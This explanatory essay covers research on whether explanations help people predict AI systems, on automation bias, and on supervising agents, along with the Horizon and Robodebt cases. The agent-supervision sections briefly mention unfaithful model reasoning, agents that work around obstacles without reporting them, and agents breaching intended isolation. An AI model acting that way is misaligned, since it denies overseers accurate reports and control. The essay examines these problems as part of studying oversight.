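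Without explanations, the students correctly predicted 63% of outputs for reviews and 71% for incomes. LIME raised the figure for incomes by 11 percentage points, and showing similar cases raised scores on the counterfactual test by almost 10. Nothing else clearly improved predictions, including the combination. The margins of error were around 8 to 13 points, so smaller benefits could have gone undetected. However, the two clear results came from 20 comparisons, and about one would be expected by chance if no explanation worked. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes an earlier study in which marking the important parts of an image didn't help people predict a model's answers to questions about it.

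An explanation can fail to help people predict a system when it doesn't apply to the new input. In one example, the model judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive, and one explanation was a rule that reviews containing "bittersweet" come out positive. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and the students had to guess. Across all the kinds of explanation, they got 7 of 13 predictions right.

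The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model had reached its output. Hase and Bansal found no sign that the students predicted better after explanations they rated highly. Higher-rated explanations might still help slightly, but a company that chooses explanations by asking users which ones they like may not pick the useful ones.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

Some models are simple enough to show in full. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some people saw its formula. Its predictions for ordinary apartments were the same in every version, so any difference in what people did had to come from how the researchers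 presented the model.

The two-fact formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In the first experiment, people who saw this formula predicted the model's output best, and those who saw the longer one predicted it worst. People with the short formula said they were slightly more confident in their model than people with the hidden eight-fact model were in theirs, but they followed it no more closely. On ordinary apartments, participants would on average have done better to copy the model's prices than to adjust them.

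The researchers had also invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula doesn't count bedrooms, so it adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and makes the price far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices closer to those in the rest of the country, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the odd layout because they were busy with the formula. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and those who then saw a formula were no worse than the others at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, the formula again made people worse at correcting the price, but the difference essentially disappeared among those who saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.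 This fits the researchers' explanation, but the message also told people to take the layout into account. It could have helped just as much if people had already noticed the bathrooms and assumed that the formula handled them properly.

So people can predict a system's output without being able to predict its errors. To see that the price was absurd, people had to know something about apartments as well as the formula. Similarly, the bookkeeper could predict that the assistant would report 31 overdue invoices without knowing that there were 38.

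### What a written explanation implies

A language model's written explanation of one answer often implies something about how it will answer other questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched the models' other answers in this way. They had language models write related questions, asked people which answers the explanations implied, and compared those with the models' actual answers.

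precision = implied answers that match the model's / all implied answers

On yes-or-no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for guessing at random. In one case, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, but then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find.

People also rated how factually correct and logical the explanations were. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.02), although raters agreed with each other moderately well (0.38). Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore make it more convincing without making it more predictable.

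A precision of 80% doesn't show that the explanations helped. The models answered 76% of the original questions correctly, so a reader who ignored the explanations and always expected a correct answer might have done almost as well. Two newer papers, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), therefore test predictions first without an explanation and then with one. If readers got 76% right without explanations and 80% with them, the explanations would have added only four percentage points.

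### Whether the reasons are the real ones

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. An explanation can be true and logical without being faithful. Even a faithful explanation may be useless to a reader. Chen and colleagues point out that the complete list of a model's numerical values is perfectly faithful, but nobody could predict anything from reading it.

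Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in precision between reasoning that a model writes before its answer and reasons it adds afterwards. Reasoning written first scored about one point better on one task and one point worse on another. They had expected it to be more precise, and it ought to be more faithful, since the model computes the answer from a text that already includes the reasoning. They suggest that the written reasoning may not match what happens inside the model, as Miles Turpin and colleagues had argued earlier that year, but they say this needs more experiments. Another possible reason is that a faithful account of one answer may not hold for the next, because the model may handle the next question differently.

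These results are dated, since many current systems reason at much greater length before they answer. GPT-4's explanations were also five or six points more precise than its predecessor's, so those of newer models may well be more precise still.

How much faithfulness matters to the bookkeeper depends on what she wants to know. To check this month's count, she can compare the assistant's reasons with the invoices, whether or not those reasons produced the count. This may be why the students in Cohen and colleagues' study did better on law-school questions when they could read the model's explanations, since a reader can check an argument without knowing where it came from. But to predict how the assistant will handle next month's list, she needs the real reasons. If it says it counted every invoice past its due date when it didn't, she will wrongly expect it to count partly paid invoices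 correctly.

### How sure the model is and how sure it sounds

A statement of confidence might help even when an explanation doesn't, because a user who knows which answers are doubtful can check only those. Language models already produce something like a confidence level, since a model that gives an option a probability of 46% before it answers is, in a sense, 46% confident in that option. But users normally see only the text, which may sound far more certain.

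*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of confidence in experiments with 301 people. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. Most lacked the knowledge to judge the answers, so they had to rely largely on the text.

Confidence can be judged by its calibration and its discrimination. It is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. It discriminates well if right answers get more confidence than wrong ones. Someone who gives every answer 55% confidence when the model is right 55% of the time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence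 than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Readers used to better answers would naturally expect too much, and they might overestimate a model less on everyday questions. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, when the models' internal confidence separated the same answers much better.

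In a second set of experiments, each explanation began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some consisted only of that phrase, while others added short or long reasons. Readers understood the phrases and had the least confidence in answers that began with "I am not sure". They also had more confidence when the explanation was longer, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination between the two was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the phrase alone, which is no real difference.

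The researchers had assigned the phrases regardless of how confident the model was. To estimate the effect of phrases that reflected the model's confidence, they reanalyzed only the cases where the two happened to match. In these cases, readers' estimates were much better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. This is promising, but nobody in the experiment used a system whose phrases consistently matched its confidence. People using such a system might learn to take "I am not sure" more seriously, or they might stop noticing it.

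Better estimates also didn't lead to better answers. Participants who answered the multiple-choice questions themselves chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful is useful only to someone who can find a better one, as the bookkeeper can by counting the invoices.

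Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the text sounds more confident than the model is. People prefer long, detailed explanations, and developers train models on people's preferences. A model that has given an answer may also tend to continue with text that supports it. If the first reason is right, users' preference for such explanations is part of what misleads them.

### Making people think first

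People may also rely on a wrong answer because they never look closely at the explanation. Cognitive forcing functions interrupt a quick decision and make people think it through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies them to writing with AI and traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and rules that make a doctor consider another diagnosis before settling on one.

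Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three such measures with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Under one measure, people decided for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation. Under another they had to click a button to see these, and under the third they had to wait 30 seconds. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

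| Help from the AI | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation straight away | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion and explanation with a forcing measure | 57% | 27% |

The forcing measures more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people avoided, but people still did much worse on those questions than they would have without the AI. Accuracy across all questions barely changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, people were right about 67% of the time with a forcing measure and 72% without one. The measures made people warier of good suggestions as well as bad ones, so they reduced overreliance without clearly improving people's judgment of when to rely on the AI. That can still be worthwhile if following a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one.

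Some participants who got the suggestion straight away also saw the AI's confidence level whenever it was low. This made no significant difference to their choices.

People found the system more complex with the forcing measures, and those who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. The measures also gave more help, on average, to people who enjoy mental effort. A 30-second wait adds 100 minutes to 200 decisions. The experiment found no significant difference between the three measures, so an office might as well use the button. Asking people to decide first takes as long as the decision itself, so the bookkeeper would have to count the invoices and would lose most of the benefit of having an assistant.

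### Making it easy to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people may reasonably skip an explanation. Checking an explanation saves no effort if it takes as much work as doing the task. Suppose the bookkeeper thinks there is a 5% chance that a count is wrong, and she would lose an hour if it were. Checking the count saves her three minutes on average (0.05 × 60), so it is reasonable for her to skip a ten-minute check but not a two-minute one.

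The researchers tested their argument with mazes. An AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Half of the 340 people in the first study also saw the AI's route to that exit marked on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, the marked route didn't reduce overreliance, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and chose the right exit more often. In further studies, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money.

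So an explanation can improve reliance without any forcing, and it may save time because people don't have to solve the maze themselves. But these explanations were unusually good because they came with a visible flaw whenever the suggestion was wrong. A language model can write a smooth argument for a false answer. Participants also found errors by checking suggestions one at a time, and the studies didn't ask them to predict where the AI would fail next.

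The bookkeeper could ask for a list of the 31 invoices the assistant counted as overdue. She could quickly confirm that each one belongs there, but the list would omit the seven the assistant missed, which are among the other 181. A table of all 212 invoices, sorted by due date and showing what each client still owes, would let her find them. The table would be a better explanation than several paragraphs about how the assistant counts, even if they described it accurately.

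### Teaching people where errors happen

Formulas and explanations often fail to help people predict when a system will be wrong. Training people on the system's typical errors targets this ability directly. Participants in a study by Stringham and colleagues got better at predicting the model's errors after such training, but their answers with the model's help were no more accurate.

Training takes time only once, before people start work, but they must remember it when a difficult case comes up. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research suggesting that measures at the moment of decision improve diagnoses more than teaching doctors about common errors in advance. The message about the unusual apartment also worked at that moment and took only a few seconds to read.

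A similar message could appear whenever the bookkeeper's list contains part payments. She wouldn't have to remember the pattern or slow down for other lists, and she knows how to count the invoices when the message appears. But someone first has to discover that part payments cause the errors. The researchers could warn people about the third bathroom because they had read the formula.

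## Supervising a system one cannot predict

So far the bookkeeper has asked the assistant for one count at a time and decided whether to accept each one. Suppose she now lets it chase late payments by itself. Every Friday it reads the ledger, writes reminders and emails them to clients, and her job is to step in if something goes wrong.

Supervising the assistant is harder than using it, because the supervisor has to know what it should do next to notice when it doesn't. If it emails 31 clients when 38 are overdue, the outbox will contain 31 correct reminders and no sign of the seven it missed. Pilots with mode confusion have the same difficulty, because they expect the autopilot to behave as it would in a different mode.

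### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why even people who know the work well may supervise its automation badly. She was writing about industrial plants where computers had taken over much of the control. Designers who think the operator is unreliable automate everything they can, which leaves the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These often include taking over when something goes wrong.

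An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in one direction and then the other. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years only watching a computer run the process may be a beginner again when she has to take over. This happens just when the process is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. She may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the process or from her own clumsy correction.

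People also find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use. Bainbridge mentioned a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would never have that experience. The bookkeeper would probably sense that 31 was low for the time of year because she has counted invoices for years, but someone who takes over her job in ten years may not notice.

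Watching a system is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

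Bainbridge argued that the supervisor's task could be impossible. A plant installs a computer because the computer can decide faster than a person and consider more information, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the plant automated the decisions because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgment should be good enough to assess them.

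This claim seems too strong for a lot of office work, where checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. The bookkeeper doesn't need to recount anything to see that one client has received the same reminder nine times.

### Out of the loop

People who watch automation instead of doing the work handle a failure more slowly or less well than people who were doing the work when it happened. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It occurs partly because the people watching have lost situation awareness, their grasp of what is going on at that moment. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have time to do this.

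*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which 30 people carried out a simulated control task. The researchers varied how much of the work the computer did, which could include watching the displays, suggesting options, choosing one and carrying it out. The automation failed several times during the experiment. While it worked, it helped people most when it carried out the chosen action. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

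Whether such automation is worthwhile therefore depends on how often it fails. Suppose it saves an operator 10 minutes on a normal day but costs her an extra two hours on a day when it fails. If f is the share of days with a failure, she breaks even when

10 × (1 − f) = 120 × f

so f is 1/13, or one failure every 13 days. With fewer failures than that, she saves time overall. But she also gets less practice at handling them, so each one may cost her more than two hours. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training for their operators.

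### Automation bias

Even an attentive supervisor may follow incorrect automated advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such advice while disregarding information that contradicts it. It can lead to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a false alert.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students near the end of their degree prescribed medicines for nine invented patients. In some cases the software gave correct warnings about prescribing errors, in others it gave incorrect ones, and in the rest it gave none. The table shows how omission errors changed compared with prescribing without software warnings, and how often students accepted a false alert.

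| Type of case | Omission errors with correct warnings | Omission errors with incorrect warnings | False alerts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | −38.3 | +33.3 | 65.8% |
| Simple, with interruptions | −46.6 | +24.5 | 53.5% |
| Complex | −39.2 | +26.7 | 51.7% |

The changes appear to be in percentage points, since every figure based on all 120 students corresponds to a whole number of students. Incorrect warnings did no more damage in complex or interrupted cases than in simple ones, so being busy can't be the main explanation.

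Warnings can still be useful despite automation bias. If only omission errors matter, the software helps overall in simple cases when it is right more than 47% of the time (33.3 / 71.6). If accepting a false alert is just as bad as missing an error, that threshold rises to about 72% (99.1 / 137.4). Most hospitals would presumably want a much more accurate system.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong automated suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when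 it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Part of this gap may exist because right suggestions helped people, rather than because wrong ones misled them. The suggestions were also wrong more often than a good working product's would be. Even so, very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. Most of these radiologists had presumably learned to read mammograms without AI, so Bainbridge's worry about the next generation applies here too.

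### Drivers who watched and still crashed

Many people first supervise a machine in a car. In Level 2 automation, the car steers and controls its own speed, while the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. *Preface to the Special Issue*, which introduces research on systems that monitor drivers, says that drivers commonly misunderstand what the car can do and get confused about which mode it is in. It adds that crash investigators have blamed overreliance on the automation.

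Drivers learn from surprises, but they may learn the wrong thing. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a Tesla driver describes the car braking from 80 miles an hour to about 40 on a clear interstate in the middle of the day. The driver then avoided the system for about a month. Braking like that is hard to miss, but drivers can't tell from it when the car will fail to brake for a real obstacle, and they may find that out only in a fatal crash.

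*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments on what drivers do when a car's automation fails to respond to an obstacle. The 106 drivers used a car whose automation was highly reliable but not perfect. After about half an hour of trouble-free driving, the car in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag in the lane, and the automation did not respond. Of the 76 drivers who met this situation, 21 (28%) hit the object, although they were looking at it.

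The researchers had told these drivers about the system's limits and their own duty to supervise it. The drivers who crashed had seen the object but apparently expected the car to deal with it. All of them trusted the automation highly, and some never put their hands on the wheel. A few may have assumed that nobody would let them have a dangerous accident on a test track. But owners of such cars may go months without a failure, which is far more misleading than half an hour without one.

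So telling people about a system's limits may not change what they expect from it in the next few seconds. Reminders from the car to look at the road can't correct those expectations either, because these drivers were already looking.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, shows how the expectation delays drivers' reactions. Drivers faced three hazards, either driving themselves or supervising a car that let them take their hands off the wheel. Most acted before the hazard had fully developed when they drove themselves, but when supervising, they first reacted later and had less time left to avoid a collision.

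A driver supervising an automated car has to predict whether the car will respond to a pedestrian as well as what the pedestrian will do, while someone driving the car herself only has to predict the pedestrian. The easiest way for the supervisor to find out whether the car will respond is to wait, but at 70 miles an hour the car travels another 31 metres every second she waits.

### Approving an agent's steps

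Software agents pose a similar problem in office work. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps and can act on the world, for example by changing files or sending messages. A small chance of a mistake at each step adds up over the whole task, as it does over the tokens of a long answer.

Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale, so most of the evidence comes from them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could let it run without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

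Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts to when it stops), and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve every action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see trouble. In a survey of 203 developers (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026), 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The usual reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%).

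The news site The Decoder was less impressed by the same data, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They interrupt 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners, and the difference may not mean that they watch more closely. If their turns last twice as long as a beginner's, and everyone is equally likely to interrupt in any given minute, the rate per turn would rise from 5% to almost 10% (1 − 0.95²). Beginners can also stop a bad action by refusing permission, which doesn't count as an interruption. And people who find agents useful enough to reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start.

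### Complacency or a better way of watching?

Beginners probably don't examine every action before approving it, so letting the agent run may not mean giving up a good safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

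The company published these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. People who click through requests quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 of them, which would exaggerate the decline. But even if people were three times as careful with their own files, they would approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

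Wu and colleagues found that developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code weren't significantly less likely to approve its actions without looking closely. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to do this (70%) than those who hadn't (43%), perhaps because people who approve more actions run into more problems. The developers reported their own habits, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

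So the two readings are compatible. People were probably already complacent about approving single steps, so those who stop lose less protection than one might think. Watching for trouble can work better than approving each step when the agent heads in the wrong direction, since this usually shows over several steps. It is a weaker safeguard against one dangerous command in a long run of sensible ones. Only 34% of Wu and colleagues' respondents gave a risky or destructive command as a reason for stepping in, about half as many as mentioned a misunderstanding. To measure the difference, researchers could plant a harmful step in the work of an agent that runs without approval and record how many experienced users stop it in time.

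The people who build agents can also misjudge them. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry into an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another did not stay isolated.

### What a supervisor needs

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of its requests for permission to run single commands. Users probably reject many of these plans because of taste rather than danger. But a plan describes the work in terms the user understands, so she can compare it with what she wanted. It also shows her what should happen next, so she is more likely to notice when it doesn't.

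Bainbridge similarly suggested that displays in industrial plants could show operators the target values next to the actual ones. The bookkeeper could use the ledger, sorted by due date, as her target. If it shows 38 overdue clients on Friday morning and the assistant has prepared 31 reminders, she can see that something is wrong without understanding the assistant.

A supervisor needs feedback, and automation can hide the signs she is looking for. An automatic controller may compensate for a growing fault, so the readings look normal until it can no longer compensate, and by then it is too late. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". An agent that works around an obstacle without mentioning it can hide a problem in the same way, though a record of its actions would at least let somebody find out afterwards. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey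 kept or checked such records.

The supervisor must have enough time to act on what she notices. Bainbridge thought that only an automatic response could deal with failures that develop within seconds. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she argued, they shouldn't build the plant. Actions in an office are easier to delay. The assistant could prepare the reminders on Friday and hold them until the bookkeeper releases them on Monday. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its models took through its public programming interface were irreversible, and gave emailing a customer as an example. At that rate, a bookkeeper who had to approve only the irreversible actions would see about 8 requests for every 1,000 actions and would have time to read them.

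*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out that drivers who have supervised a car for a long time need a while to regain their awareness of the situation. In an emergency they may not have that time, yet people hold them responsible for crashes they couldn't reasonably have avoided.

Authority means that the bookkeeper can stop the system without first proving that it is wrong. If her manager blames her for every late reminder, she will release the batch on Monday whether or not the numbers match. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Doing so kept the operators in practice, though the managers may have seen it as disobedience. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. The bookkeeper could do the reminders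 herself one Friday a month, which would keep up her skill and give her a list to compare with the assistant's.

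## Official decisions that rest on software few people understand

The bookkeeper can recount the invoices if she doubts the assistant. When an institution accuses people based on a computer's figures, they often can't check those figures because the institution holds the records, and it has already decided to believe the software. Two of the best-documented cases come from Britain and Australia, and neither involved machine learning.

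### Shortfalls that weren't real

In 1999, the British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of the branches, entered every sale and payment, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office expected the sub-postmaster to pay the difference. But faults in Horizon could make money appear to be missing when it wasn't. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000.

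In a High Court judgment of December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser described many of Horizon's faults. At the Dalmellington branch in Scotland, a sub-postmistress recorded receiving £8,000 in cash. The screen didn't move on, so she pressed the key again, and each press recorded another £8,000. After four presses, Horizon had recorded £32,000, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

A sub-postmaster using the Post Office's Horizon software could see the screen, the cash in the safe and a few weeks of her own transactions, but not Fujitsu's records of known errors. She also had no way of seeing that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. At the end of each accounting period she had to accept Horizon's figure to keep trading, and the system had no button for disputing it.

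Jo Hamilton, who ran a Post Office branch in a Hampshire village, has described phoning the helpline about a shortfall of around £2,000 and watching it double as she followed the instructions. The BBC reports that the Post Office prosecuted her in 2006 over £36,000. She pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft, and the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

### Why managers and courts believed the figures

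Horizon was right most of the time, so many people at the Post Office had reason to trust it. But they were wrong to infer that any particular shortfall was real. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts once a month and the software gets 99.99% of the balances right. It will still produce about 14 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 20, software errors account for 14 of the 34 shortfalls, or about 41%. No jury should convict on those odds without other evidence. Managers who were sure of the system could also take each new shortfall as proof that it was catching thieves, so the growing number of cases didn't make them doubt it.

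The public inquiry concluded that Post Office bosses should have known the Horizon system was faulty but maintained that it was accurate, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The inquiry has yet to publish its detailed account of who knew what. Its chair, Williams (2026), wrote in July in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the remaining five volumes were still some months away.

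The courts started from a legal presumption that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone who wanted to use a computer's statement as evidence to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the statement's accuracy. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repealing section 69 in 1997, and the presumption replaced it in 2000. But if a defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the other side must prove that it didn't.

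To do that, a sub-postmaster needed evidence of a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu had it. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports that the Post Office knew of bugs an operator wouldn't notice and didn't disclose them to the people it prosecuted. It also reports the barrister Paul Marshall's argument that the Law Commission relied on the false beliefs that operators can see most computer errors and cause most of them. Those beliefs are wrong about Dalmellington, where the screen gave the sub-postmistress no sign that her keystrokes were adding money to the accounts, though they may hold for simple mistakes such as leaving caps lock on.

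### How much the presumption mattered

The legal presumption that computers are reliable may have done less harm than its critics suppose. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its author knows of no sub-postmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. When the Post Office sued Lee Castleton over a shortfall of about £26,000, the judge put the burden of proof on him because he had signed the accounts. Castleton, who had no lawyer at the trial, lost in 2007 and went bankrupt.

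Section 69 was also a weak safeguard. In a 1993 shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that the tills had been working. A Fujitsu engineer could probably have satisfied the same test for Horizon. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blames the convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and points out that changing the presumption wouldn't stop people from misleading a court.

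A duty to show reliability would at least have made the Post Office call a witness whom the defence could question about known faults. The Post Office seems to have thought the rule mattered, since it argued for repealing section 69 when the Law Commission asked for views.

### Where reform stands in late 2026

The presumption remains in force. The government's call for evidence closed in April 2025, and in March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a clause to abolish the presumption. Under it, courts would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew the clause, trusting the minister to deal with the problem through court rules instead.

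The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate (*1 May 2026 minutes*, 2026). The drafts would encourage people to comply with two existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Those sections mainly concern information that people put into business records or machines, so the rules would leave the presumption in place. The drafts are not yet law. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, do not amend the part on hearsay, where the new rules would go.

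The main objection to abolition is practical, because nearly every criminal case now includes evidence from a computer. The committee discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that the computer worked. The ministry therefore wants any reform to cover only evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readouts. This distinction is hard to draw, since a breathalyser also calculates its reading. In the March debate, Lord Arbuthnot cited the minister's letter on France, Germany and India, which are all stricter about digital evidence, and observed that their criminal courts still function.

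Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, propose putting the burden on the prosecution and sorting software into three tiers of scrutiny by complexity. In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has considered a draft rule under which judges would vet machine-generated output before trial in much the same way as expert testimony (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2025). In May 2026 the committee held the draft rule back for further study.

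### Debts from an average

Complexity can be a poor guide to danger. Horizon was too big for one person to understand, but the rule at the heart of Australia's Robodebt scheme takes one line:

assumed income per fortnight = yearly income / 26

The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and reclaimed welfare benefits that people had supposedly received by mistake. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered much longer periods. The software spread the income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt if the result didn't match what the person had reported at the time.

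Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefits. She then loses her job and receives $550 a fortnight in benefits for the other half. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

| | Her real income | Income the rule assumes | Benefit she received | Benefit the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | $2,000 | $1,000 | $0 | – |
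| 13 fortnights out of work | $0 | $1,000 | $550 | $100 |

The assumed $1,000 is $900 over the limit, so the rule cuts her benefit by $450. Over 13 fortnights, that adds up to a calculated debt of $5,850, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year are among the least likely to have such a steady income. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

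### Who could have noticed

The error could be found with simple arithmetic, and several people found it. Before the scheme, officials who saw a mismatch would usually ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the people accused of owing money had to provide the evidence themselves, and might have to find payslips several years old. If they couldn't, or didn't reply, the department could use the average. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors in 2017 that debts were wrong. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average alone didn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal or change its practice, and because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, other claimants couldn't learn from them.

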